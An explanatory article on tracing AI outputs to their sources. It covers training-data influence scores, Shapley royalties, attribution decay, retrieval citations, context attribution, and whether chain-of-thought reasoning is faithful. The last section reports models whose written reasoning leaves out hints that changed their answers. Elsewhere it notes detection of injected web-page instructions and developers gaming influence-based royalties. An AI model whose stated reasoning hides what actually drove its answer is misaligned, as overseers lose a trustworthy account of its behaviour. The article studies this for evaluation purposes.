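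If training documents influence an output, giving them more weight should also have the opposite effect to removing them. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* on four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used influence scores to find the fine-tuning examples that most increased or decreased a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weight by other amounts did not help.

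Rewriting the answers in the same examples worked much better than deleting the examples, and better than rewriting random ones. The scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite to change the model's behaviour, but the deletions gave little evidence that the original answers had caused that behaviour. A developer that tried only the rewriting could easily have wrongly concluded that they had.

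Few developers will retrain a large model to check a list of documents. They can instead run these tests on the fine-tuning stage, or on a smaller model trained on the same text, as long as they say so. Anyone who receives such a list should ask how many documents the developer removed, how much the output changed compared with random removals, and how many seeds the developer used. If nobody has tested the list by removing documents, it is only a prediction, and a publisher should not use it to decide which authors to pay.

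## When no single source can be named

Even exact retraining, which influence functions try to approximate, can give a score of zero to every page that taught a model a fact. Suppose $k$ pages in a model's training data state when Seattle built the Space Needle, and any one of them is enough for the model to learn the date. If $k$ is 1, deleting that page removes the fact. If $k$ is 2 or more, deleting just one page changes nothing, so each page scores zero, even though deleting all of them would remove the fact.

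### Sharing credit among interchangeable pages

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides up the whole effect even when no page has an effect of its own. Imagine adding contributors to the training data one at a time and retraining after each addition. Each contributor gets credit for the improvement that follows its arrival. Since this depends on who arrived earlier, the method averages over every possible order:

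$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[ v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) \right].$$

Here $n$ is the number of contributors, $P$ is the set of contributors who arrived before contributor $i$, and $v$ is the value of a model trained on a given set's data. The Shapley share of $i$ is $\phi_i$ divided by the sum of all contributors' $\phi$.

In the Space Needle example, $v$ is 1 if the model can give the correct date and 0 otherwise. The first of the $k$ pages to be added gets all the credit. Each page comes first equally often, so each gets $1/k$.

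| Pages that state the fact | Leave-one-out effect of each page | Effect of removing all of them | Shapley share of each page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.001 |

The result also depends on who counts as a contributor. Suppose one publisher owns 998 of the 1,000 pages and two bloggers own one each. If each page counts as a contributor, the publisher gets 99.8% of the credit. If each owner counts as a contributor, all three get a third, because any one owner's pages would have been enough for the model to learn the date. An owner could therefore gain credit by republishing its own work under the first method, or by splitting into two companies under the second.

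Real training is less clear-cut, since a model may need to read a fact several times before it learns it. But experiments have found large effects for groups of texts. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) deleted one type of text at a time from arithmetic data and continued training small language models on the rest. Without worked examples, the models solved none of 200 test problems, compared with averages of about 130 in one setup and 160 in another after random deletions. The models needed the worked examples as a group, but this does not show that they needed any single one.

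*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that the influence scores of single texts do not add up to the influence of the whole group, partly because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble each other. The paper's method adds a term for how examples interact, and it predicted the results of retraining without whole groups much better than earlier influence methods did.

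### Attribution decay in image generators

In August 2026, Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT reported that each training image has less influence on an image generator as its training set grows, an effect they call attribution decay. They studied diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps.

MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) avoids retraining by building each generator as an ensemble of smaller components, each trained on a different slice of the data. Any given image is therefore used to train only some of the components. Switching those off and running the rest from the same starting noise shows what the generator would have produced without that image.

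They did this for each item in the training data and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. For a generated picture $x$, it is

$$R(x) = \max_u \, d(x, x_{-u}),$$

where $x_{-u}$ is the picture generated without item $u$, and $d$ measures how much two pictures differ, either pixel by pixel or in meaning. If the radius is close to zero, no single removal would have changed the picture much.

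Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on sets of 256 to 162,770 images from seven public collections. The radius shrank as a power law of training set size, so each tenfold increase in data reduced it by about the same factor. The radius still shrank with more data when they removed a fixed fraction of the images instead of just one, and when the generators responded to text prompts.

They also removed larger units. Kaptur, a website about imaging technology, reports that a unit was every picture of one person in six ensembles and every work by one artist in two. Removing everything by the fifteenth-century painter Robert Campin from training data of 1,336 artworks changed one generated picture substantially, while removing everything by Thomas Jones from 50,000 artworks left another essentially unchanged. The finding about artists is less secure than the one about single images because it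 comes from only two ensembles.

The ensemble design could affect the results. Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) note in *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* that switching off components leaves a smaller ensemble than retraining would. This probably makes the measured changes too large, so it would not explain why they shrink. A more serious possibility is that combining many components makes an ensemble less sensitive to any one image than a conventional generator is. Dai and Gifford's best answer is that they found the same decay when they trained 1,282 separate models from scratch. However, they trained these models on small sets of handwritten digits, so the check does not cover the larger collections.

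### How far the finding reaches

Some news coverage went further than the evidence. Gizmodo's *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI* (2026) said the study had found such proof impossible. Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) suggested that a generator trained without any of Picasso's work might still produce something like a Picasso. That could happen if the training data still contained imitations, parodies and photographs of gallery walls, but the generator would then be learning from Picasso indirectly.

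Memorised pictures are an exception. According to Kaptur, the paper notes that commercial generators still produce near-copies of training images about once in a million outputs. At that rate, a service that makes ten million pictures a day would produce about ten near-copies. Anyone can name the work behind such a picture, although deleting one file might not prevent the near-copy if the training data contain hundreds of reproductions of that work.

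Dai and Gifford suspect that redundancy explains attribution decay in general. If so, removing duplicates from the training data, which developers do to reduce memorisation, might make outputs easier to attribute.

They also tested the common practice of naming the training image that most resembles an output as its source. As training sets grew, the share of wrong attributions rose towards 100%. The decay probably explains part of this rise, since any named image is wrong if no single image made a difference. An illustrator may find that her drawing resembles an output, but at this scale the resemblance is weak evidence that her file influenced it. The law professor James Grimmelmann told MIT that courts will need other ways of assessing copying.

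The largest training set in the study is about 6,000 times smaller than the billion or so images behind a commercial generator. If the power law continues, a typical image would have a tiny effect in such a generator. Whether language models show the same decay is an open question. Text on the web is also highly redundant, so common facts and phrases probably behave similarly. A fact that only two local newspapers reported is more like the Campin case, because a model could have learned it from few other pages. Some of a model's outputs may therefore have a nameable source while most do not.

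### Learning from sentences that lack the pattern

A language model can also learn something from text that never states it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* examines this for 15 grammatical patterns, using five small models trained on 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. One pattern is that a word like "themselves" must agree with the subject even when another noun comes between them, as in "The patients who bought a couch hurt themselves". A sentence such as "The actors portray themselves" has no noun in between but could still help a model learn the rule.

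For each pattern, the researchers ranked the training sentences by influence and set aside those that contained the pattern. They then deleted the 60,000 highest-ranked of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy on the pattern fell by a median of 12 percentage points more than when they deleted random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, and it appeared for every pattern in all five models. Deleting the sentences selected for one pattern barely affected accuracy on the others, so those sentences helped mainly with that pattern.

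A median of only 5.7% of the 60,000 most influential sentences were direct examples, meaning that they contained the pattern. For the five patterns common enough to test, deleting 60,000 direct examples did less damage than deleting the indirect ones. This comparison is biased towards indirect evidence, because the researchers deleted the highest-ranked indirect sentences but a random sample of the direct ones. Their hand-written filters may also have missed some direct examples, and the largest drops were generally in patterns that the models had barely learned.

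Even so, the experiment identifies a group of texts that made a difference, which removing single texts could not do. But it does not help identify an individual author. If the 60,000 sentences contributed equally to the median drop, each would account for 0.0002 percentage points, and most of their writers would not recognise the pattern in what they wrote.

### Whether anyone is owed anything

Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, shows a picture from a generator trained on the work of 744 artists. The developer could argue to each artist in turn that it owes her nothing because the generator would produce the same picture without her work, and buyers rarely pay much for something they can easily do without. It would then pay nobody, although, as Dai also says, the model would not exist if every artist withdrew. Similarly,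 a politician who wins by ten thousand votes would have won without any one of her supporters, but she still owes her victory to the people who voted for her.

Redundancy matters to the size of a payment. The thousandth page about the Space Needle adds little to what a model can do, and paying for every page as if it were the only one would reward repetition. The Shapley share reflects this by giving each of the thousand pages a thousandth of the credit instead of none. It cannot determine how much the developer should pay in total or whether the developer should have asked for permission.

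A developer may also owe an artist for using her work, whatever effect the work has on an output. Yavuz notes that a company could be liable for how it trained a model even if nobody can attribute a particular picture. Kaptur says that Dai and Gifford's paper suggests developers could cite the difficulty of attribution to rebut a claim that they had access to a work, which is part of proving infringement. This looks like a weak defence against an artist with a training record that lists her file. Dai told Yavuz that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is", so the defence would also favour the companies that copied the most.

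### Royalties in proportion to influence

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose paying copyright owners by Shapley share. They define the value of a set of owners' data by how much more likely it makes the output than a baseline model would, for example one trained only on public-domain works:

$$v(S) = \log \frac{p_S(x)}{p_\emptyset(x)}.$$

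Suppose that training on Ana's novels makes a passage 8 times as likely, training on Ben's makes it 4 times as likely, and training on both makes it 16 times as likely. In base-2 logarithms, these increases are 3, 2 and 4. Ana's novels add 3 if they come first and 2 if they come second, so she gets the average, 2.5. Ben's add 2 or 1, so he gets 1.5. Ana would receive 62.5 cents of a one-dollar royalty, and Ben would receive 37.5 cents. Removing only Ana's novels lowers the total by 2, and removing only Ben's lowers it by 1, so these leave-one-out effects leave a quarter of the value unassigned.

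Wang and colleagues tested this formula on image models, with Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt as the owners. The artist whose style a picture most resembled got the largest share. For pictures unrelated to any of the four, the shares were nearly equal. They consider this result sensible, but it shows a weakness in the formula. The shares always add up to 100%, so unless a contract adjusts the total, artists who contributed almost nothing divide the same sum as artists who contributed a lot.

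The larger obstacle is the number of models, one for each combination of data owners. Four owners have 16 combinations, but 30 have more than a billion. Approximations and sampling reduce the work, and Wang and colleagues expect the scheme to work best with a few owners whose data each make a clear difference. They warn that very small sources would get small and unreliable shares, which would apply to an individual novelist in a web-scale corpus.

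Murata and colleagues, at Sony, avoid the retraining by starting with a fixed base model and training a separate add-on for each source, using only that source's data. A rule chosen in advance determines from the prompt how much of each add-on to use. Deleting an add-on gives exactly the model they would have built without that source, so they can test any combination of sources without further training.

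The pictures kept their quality, but the model did not always use every relevant source. When a prompt called for two sources, such as an artist's style and an invented character, the best version used both in up to 64% of pictures, compared with at most 26% for similar designs. The design also cannot give credit for anything the base model had already learned, so an artist whose work was used to train the base model would get nothing for it.

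Morreale, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), also at Sony, doubt that estimates of training influence are reliable enough for music royalties. They distinguish the works that train a music system from the works it uses when it generates a piece, and propose direct attribution instead of estimates. Neither Sony approach would reveal whose writing shaped the weights of existing language models.

### How a developer could shift the credit

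If payments to authors depend on influence scores, a developer saves money whenever an author's score falls. Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) argue in *FU-AUTHOR* that a developer could lower these scores with ordinary adjustments after the main training, without altering the authors' texts, breaking the payment rules or knowing which scoring method the auditor uses.

They tested this on a model with 11 million weights, trained on 20 popular books. They treated 15 of the books as works the developer had to pay for and five as free. For each piece of generated text, an auditor divided the payment equally among the 1,000 highest-scoring training examples. Before the adjustments, 72 cents of every dollar went to the 15 paid books. Afterwards, they received 26 cents with TRAK and 60 cents with another influence method, LoGra. The rest went to the free books.

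If influence methods determine what authors are paid, a developer can lower an author's pay by training the model more thoroughly on that author's book, because a text's gradient shrinks as the model learns it.

Keating and colleagues also say that the developer keeps the value of the authors' work, but their results only partly support this. After the adjustments, GPT-4o recognised the style of the right book in 82% of cases, up from 67%. But the model's accuracy at predicting unseen passages from the paid books fell from 68% to 48%. A milder version cut the authors' TRAK payments to 47 cents, with accuracy at 58%. A commercial developer would hesitate to accept such large drops in accuracy, though they might be smaller in a much larger model.

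They do not claim that every payment scheme has this flaw. An auditor could score a version of the model saved before the adjustments, but those scores would describe a model that customers do not use. Authors could cheat too. Wang and colleagues mention that an owner might pad its dataset with AI-generated images or images it does not own.

### Paying authors as a group

Collecting societies have long paid authors without working out what each copy was worth to its reader. ALCS, a British society with more than 130,000 members, collects money for uses such as photocopying. In September 2026 it announced a payment of about £12.4 million to 31,569 writers, an average of £394. The law firm Venable (2026) notes that music royalties also rely on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. An inexact allocation can still be useful, as long as the people it pays accept the rules.

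Collective licensing also addresses the bargaining problem that redundancy creates. Losing one writer's books would have little effect on a developer, but losing those of most of a country's writers might do it serious harm. Several societies now offer licences for AI training. CLA's *AI Training Licensing for Businesses* describes a British licence for published text that covers training, fine-tuning and retrieval, and protects the developer against infringement claims by third parties.

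These licences are voluntary, and Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* questions whether they can do enough. They cover only authors who know about them and join, so a developer still lacks permission to use everyone else's work. Large AI companies can also bypass the societies and deal directly with big publishers. Collective licences for AI training were still rare in the EU in 2025, according to an EU Council questionnaire from that year.

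Pasquale and Sun (2024) propose a compulsory levy on AI providers to compensate authors who do not object to the use of their work. According to Bot Populi's *Who Pays for the Commons*, a working paper that the Indian government released in December 2025 proposes compulsory payments linked to revenue, which collecting societies would distribute to registered rights holders.

The most detailed recent plan is Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). Companies that sell access to models trained on publicly available content would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into a single fund, so nobody would have to trace an output to its sources. Most of the money would go to creators and rights holders through collecting societies, with a guaranteed share for authors and performers. The rest would support libraries, archives, open knowledge projects and public service media. Open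 Future consulted two AI developers, Mistral and Black Forest Labs. It has not yet settled how large the payments and shares should be.

In return, rights holders would lose the power to keep their work out of training unless they put it behind a paywall or another access control. For a novelist who objects to AI on principle, a share of the fund would be poor compensation. Wolters Kluwer also notes that international copyright law allows only limited exceptions to authors' rights, so a compulsory licence narrow enough to comply may not give developers the certainty they want.

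A fund must still decide how to divide the money. Equal payments are cheap to administer but give a poet with one pamphlet as much as a novelist with thirty books. Payments by amount of text require a record of the training data and would encourage people to publish filler. Influence measurements could help divide the money among a few broad groups, such as news, fiction, academic work and code. Including or excluding each of four groups gives only 16 combinations, which a developer could test on smaller models, and removing a whole group is much more likely to have a measurable effect than removing one author. Each society could then divide its group's share by sales, library loans or whatever rule its members prefer. If the parties fixed the division among groups for several years in advance, a developer would gain less from adjusting its model to change the influence measurements.

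## Attaching sources to an answer as it is written

A fund can pay authors without knowing whose work shaped a given answer, but a reader who wants to verify that answer needs a specific page to check it against. Software can provide one much more easily if it retrieves documents before the model answers, because it then has an exact list of the documents in the model's context.

### From a question to a footnote

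Suppose a shop assistant asks the company's chatbot how long a customer has to return a faulty kettle. A typical system works as follows:

1. The software splits the company's documents into passages of a paragraph or so and gives each one an identifier, such as "returns-14".
2. It searches for passages that resemble the question, by shared words, similar vectors or both, and keeps the best few.
3. It puts these passages and their identifiers into the context, along with the question and an instruction to cite.
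4. The model writes "Customers have 30 days", followed by "returns-14".
5. The software turns the identifier into a link to the passage.

With web pages, the search comes first and the splitting afterwards.

The model produces "returns-14" the same way as the words before it, by predicting likely tokens. The software can reject an identifier that doesn't exist, but nothing in this process forces the model to cite the passage that led it to write "30 days".

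Many errors arise before the model writes anything. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from searches that found nothing relevant enough. In another 32.7%, the chatbot answered from a source on the same topic that gave different facts. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, which BBC Hindi had put at 7%. A chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10–12%, and answered 10%. The researchers counted this answer as wrong, although a link to that site would have supported it.

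### Stored quotations and generated ones

Creative Commons' *Attribution in the Age of AI*, a July 2026 article written with the nonprofit OpenMined, describes two ways to show readers a supporting quotation. In one, used by the Citations feature of Anthropic's Claude, software copies stored passages word for word into the answer. Readers can therefore rely on the wording, as long as the stored copy is accurate and up to date. But fixed passages can split a text in awkward places. If an exception such as "unless the customer has damaged it" falls in the next passage, the reader sees an accurate quotation that omits it.

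Pleias-RAG, a family of small open models from the company behind Common Corpus, writes the answer and the quotation together. These models can quote just the words that matter, starting and ending anywhere in the source. But a model that predicts a quotation token by token can get the wording wrong, so "30 days" might come out as "30 working days". A developer could catch such errors by searching the fetched documents for each exact quotation and withholding any that isn't found. This check takes very little computation, and with it the two designs would offer nearly the same guarantee about wording.

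Neither design guarantees that the passage supports the claim or that the model relied on it, and neither can make a bad source reliable. OpenEvidence, a service for medical professionals, searches only vetted medical literature to avoid unreliable sources.

### Whether the source supports the claim

Take an answer with 10 factual claims. Eight have a citation, and for six of those eight the cited page supports the claim. One can summarise this in three ways:

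- 8 of 10 claims have a citation, so coverage is 80%.
- 6 of 8 citations support their claims, so citation precision is 75%.
- 6 of 10 claims have a citation that supports them, so citation recall is 60%.

A company could truthfully advertise any of these figures, but the last is closest to what a reader needs. A system can easily raise its precision by citing less. If it cited only its three safest claims, it would score 100% but leave the other seven without support. The two claims with bad citations are probably worse than the two with none, because a reader may take a link as evidence for the claim.

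Models sometimes cite web addresses that do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) puts the share of fabricated addresses at 3–13% and notes that tests of whether a cited page supports a claim usually assume the page exists. If 10 of 100 citations are fabricated and 80% of the other 90 support their claims, precision is 72% across all 100 citations, rather than the 80% found by checking only the real pages.

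A citation with a working link can still be inaccurate, so the link is little reassurance. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested deep research agents, which search the web many times and write long reports. With the strongest models, over 94% of links worked and over 80% led to relevant pages, but only 39–77% of the citations were factually accurate. Accuracy fell as the agents searched more, though the links looked just as good.

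Other tests have given different results. On one set of 100 research tasks, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another test, the best system reached 65% for citation quality. These tests use different questions and standards, so one product's score on one test can't be fairly compared with another product's score on a different test.

### Missing and misleading sources in practice

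The Creative Commons article reports that more than 30% of answers from leading search-enabled models gave no attribution. The figure comes from *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), in which Strauss, Yang and colleagues analysed 13,929 answers from March and April 2025 and found no citation in 4,170 of them, just under 30%. The share without a citation was 92% for Google's Gemini models, 25% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11% for Perplexity's Sonar. The companies have since replaced these models. The answers were collected through programming interfaces, so the companies' apps may have displayed sources differently.

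Up to half of the uncited answers may have had no page to cite, because the logs record no search for 2,179 answers. The lack of a search could explain 1,242 of GPT-4o's 1,309 uncited answers. Gemini's missing citations are harder to excuse, because in at least 1,381 answers it visited pages but cited none of them.

Strauss and colleagues also criticise models for citing fewer pages than they visit. Sonar typically visited ten pages and cited five. This is weaker evidence of a failure to give credit, because some of the uncited pages may have contributed nothing to the answer. The logs do not record which pages the model used, and OpenAI's logs seem to omit some of the pages its model visited.

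In June and July 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news for the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). According to a summary by the German broadcaster DW, also titled *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 31% of more than 3,000 answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. The EBU was still citing the results a year later, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows.

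In *AI News Audit*, a Canadian study from March 2026, Bridgman and Owen asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about 140 recent articles with web search switched on. Of the answers, 52% linked to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text. When they asked for sources directly, the rate of naming rose to between 74% for Grok and 97% for Claude. Bridgman and Owen call the omission a design choice, since the models could evidently name their sources.

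When the models' search was switched off, 92% of the answers that showed knowledge of a news story gave no source. This is less clearly a fault, because without search the model has no page to point to, and an outlet it names from memory may be a guess.

A low citation rate can be a sign that an AI company is respecting a publisher's wishes. Every question in the Stanford test came from a BBC story, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet never cited the BBC and GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers, compared with 28.5% for Grok 4. The BBC tells AI companies not to crawl its site, and the researchers think companies that comply will cite it less.

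Regulators have started to set rules for attribution in search. In June 2026 the UK's competition authority ordered Google to take steps to attribute search content clearly and accurately, and to publish an explanation of its methods that users can understand.

### Whether the model used the source

One can test whether a passage affected an answer by removing it from the context and recalculating how likely the same answer is. For a question $Q$, an answer $R$ and a context $C$, the score of passage $c_i$ is

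$$s_i = \log p(R \mid C, Q) - \log p(R \mid C \setminus c_i, Q).$$

Suppose the chatbot gives "30 days" a probability of 0.8 with all the passages in the context, and 0.1 without the returns policy. The policy scores $\log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08$. If removing a passage about warranties lowers the probability only to 0.78, that passage scores 0.03.

This is a leave-one-out effect for the context rather than the training data, so it requires no retraining. *Jevidence* (2026) notes that a context of $m$ passages takes $m + 1$ runs of the model. That is practical for five passages, but doing it for every sentence in a long report takes a lot of compute.

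Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, found a way to use fewer runs:

1. Remove a random selection of sentences, about half of them on average.
2. Calculate the probability $p$ of the original answer, and convert it to log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the log-odds by adding up a weight for each sentence that remains. A penalty pushes most of the weights to zero.

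Each sentence's weight is its score. Usually only a few sentences matter to any one statement, so the method can work with fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a context of 98 sentences. In tests with two small open models, the method with 32 runs identified influential sentences at least as well as the alternatives, which included measuring text similarity and using the model's attention weights (how strongly it draws on each earlier token).

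A removal test can find text that influenced an answer but that a search for supporting passages would miss. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, no passage supports the claim, but the misread sentence should still get a high score. Instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page should also score highly. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, such instructions got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

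Repetition causes the same problem here as in training data. If two passages both state the 30-day limit, leave-one-out gives both a score near zero. ContextCite sometimes removes both at once, so it should give each about half of the effect. But if ten passages state the limit, a random selection removes all of them only once in 1,024 tries on average, so 32 runs would usually show no effect. OpenMined is experimenting with Shapley values, which would divide the credit equally but take 1,024 runs to calculate exactly for ten sources.

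Later methods mostly try to reduce the computation required. AttriBoT removes large blocks of text first, then tests smaller pieces of the blocks that matter. AT2 learns to combine a model's attention weights to predict the effects of random removals. It can then score a context without removing anything. During training, AT2 hides tokens by blocking attention to them, but *Jevidence* points out that this does not fully hide a token in Qwen models with a different kind of attention layer. *SelfCite* (2025) applies the removal idea to training by rewarding a model for citing sentences that are necessary and sufficient for its answer.

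Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of runs need not grow with the length of the prompt. To estimate the effect of removing each token to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, their method needs a number of runs proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this comes to about 215, times an unknown constant, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. The paper also proves that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do substantially better. The guarantee holds only if the joint effects of many tokens fade quickly enough, and each run takes more computation than an ordinary one. The paper tests the method on a model with one billion weights.

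Most of these methods need token probabilities that the companies behind the leading closed models do not release. A user of a closed chatbot must therefore rely on the provider to run the test.

### Citations for answers from memory

A removal test is hard to interpret when the model can produce the answer without the source. A model's weights probably contain the opening date of the Space Needle, though probably not a returns policy. Removing a page about the tower may therefore barely change the probability of "1962", even if the model took the date from that page.

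Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, avoid this problem by changing the fact instead of removing it. For the Space Needle, they would replace "1962" with, say, "1987" throughout the fetched passages and ask the question again. If the model answers "1987", it used the passages, but if it still answers "1962", it relied on memory. They tested six open models on questions whose answers contain a number, most often a date.

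| Model | Answers from memory | Share of those with a citation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% |

When the four larger models answered from memory, they still cited a passage nearly every time, about as often as when they answered from the passages. Here the models had not used the passages they cited, and the citations were also wrong, because every passage now stated a different date from the one in the answer.

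The rates depend on how implausible the false date is. For the 7B Qwen model, the rate was 4.6% when the false date was two to five years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Real pages seldom contradict what a model has learned so sharply, so these figures do not measure how often a chatbot answers from memory in ordinary use. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave a more useful answer that included both the false date and the one it had learned, and noted that the source seemed wrong.

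Abbas and colleagues then tried to detect the answers from memory without relying on changed facts. They first used an automatic support checker, a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another, but it did no better than chance. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with what it has written. That cannot explain this result, because none of the altered passages agreed with the answers from memory. The checker apparently missed the changed date, which is a reason to distrust such checkers even for the simpler job of measuring citation accuracy. Their argument does hold in ordinary use, where a page that agrees with the model's memory supports the answer whether or not the model used it.

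Removal tests did little better. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1, removing single passages scored between 0.54 and 0.67, depending on the model. ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model it was tested on. The best methods compared the model's predictions for only the disputed date, with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79.

Even this comparison mainly detects what a model knows rather than what it used to answer. The 7B Qwen model could give 220 of the original answers without any passages, yet in 191 of those cases it followed the altered passage. When the researchers used the comparison to flag suspect citations, fewer than half of the flags were correct on any model.

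*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts AttriBoT to the same problem. It adds up the drops in the answer's probability from removing each passage, and treats a passage as the source of the answer if it accounts for at least an average share of the total. This rule names at least one passage whenever any removal lowers the probability, however slightly, so a model that answered entirely from memory could still appear to have used a source.

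A shop assistant checking the returns policy only needs a page that supports the answer. Whether the model used the page it cites matters more to publishers whose income depends on citations. Perplexity's Comet Plus, for example, pays participating publishers when an answer cites them, among other cases. If a model answered from memory and a citation was then added, the cited page's publisher would be paid even though the page contributed nothing, while the sites where the model learned the fact would get no money.

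### Building sources in before the answer

A developer can also prepare for attribution during training. Khalifa and colleagues' method puts an identifier into every training document and teaches the model to name it. Ten-token identifiers for the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B-Instruct would add 32 billion tokens, only 0.7% of the total. The main drawback is that the model has to train on the labelled documents, so a developer cannot simply add the ability to a finished model. The model can also name the wrong document, because it still predicts the identifier. Readers could catch such mistakes only if the developer kept the documents available, which copyright may prevent.

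Another option is to train a separate module on each owner's data, like Sony's add-ons for image generators. Wührl and colleagues list this approach among those relevant to attribution. The developer can switch off a module to see its effect, and an owner who withdraws can take their module away.

Modules need extra storage and somewhat reduce the model's quality. Modules trained separately cannot learn from connections between different owners' texts. A hundred modules of a billion weights each add 100 billion weights, although a single answer need not use them all. Testing ten modules one at a time takes eleven runs, including a baseline, and the answer can be traced only to an owner, not to a specific page.

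In *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, OpenMined argues that data owners now face an all-or-nothing choice, because once they hand over their data, the data contribute to every prediction the model makes. OpenMined proposes attribution-based control, under which owners could choose which predictions their data support. A hospital might let its records inform answers to medical researchers but not to insurers. The Creative Commons article describes a retrieval-based version, in which the software queries data where they are stored instead of copying them into a central index.

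OpenMined estimates that a million times more data exist than developers can now obtain for training, so even a small share could be valuable. But owners would have to run servers and set rules for how their data are used, and a question sent to many owners would take at least as long as the slowest reply. A query can also reveal what the user is working on, and hiding that would take extra computation. Since owners could change their minds about sharing at any time, an employee who had to justify a decision a year later might be unable to get the same answer, or even open its sources, unless someone had saved a copy.

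## Testing the reasoning a model writes out

A model can give reasons that did not produce its answer, just as it can cite a page it did not use. Many current models write a chain of thought, often thousands of tokens long, before answering. It reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and researchers often treat it as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o sort 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. In about 22% of them, and in 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims depended on the written steps matching the model's computation.

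### Why useful reasoning can be a poor report

In an example from Barez and colleagues, someone asks a model for the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The model writes that the hypotenuse is 13 cm, then adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing down the 13 helps because a model does only a limited amount of calculation before each token, and once "13" is in the context, only an addition remains.

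The text can help in this way without being an accurate account of how the model works. Reinforcement learning usually rewards the final answer, so training favours whatever text leads to right answers. A model may write that the hypotenuse is 16 cm, then add 13 instead without comment, and still reach 30. Someone who followed the written steps would get 33. The 13 must have come from a calculation or a memory that the text leaves out.

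### Four requirements

Barez and colleagues set four requirements for a faithful chain of thought:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer. If someone can replace a step with its opposite and the answer stays the same, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer comes from the reasoning. Suppose the prompt contains the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and the model copies it as its last step. The earlier steps may all be correct, but the 32 came from the prompt.
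- **Completeness.** The reasoning discloses every factor that was critical to the answer. It need not describe every calculation inside the model, but here it would have to mention the line in the prompt.
- **Soundness.** The steps meet the proper standards for the subject, such as logic or law.

They call all four necessary, but they also say that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The second claim is more convincing, since if a model confuses perimeter with area, an accurate report of its reasoning has to include that mistake. Completeness probably matters most to someone contesting a refused loan.

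### Planting a hint

The most common test checks whether a chain of thought mentions something that researchers know changed the answer. It works as follows:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a different, wrong answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. If the model switches to B, check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

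The score is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. If a model switches on 80 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 20 of those cases, it scores 25%. The other 120 questions don't count, because the hint may not have influenced those answers. *CRoS* (2026), which presents a training method for more faithful reasoning, adds two precautions. It uses only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint, so that a switch is less likely to be an ordinary mistake. It also avoids multiple choice, where a model that guesses will sometimes pick the hinted answer by chance.

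Early tests found that models' written reasoning often left out what had influenced their answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models example multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

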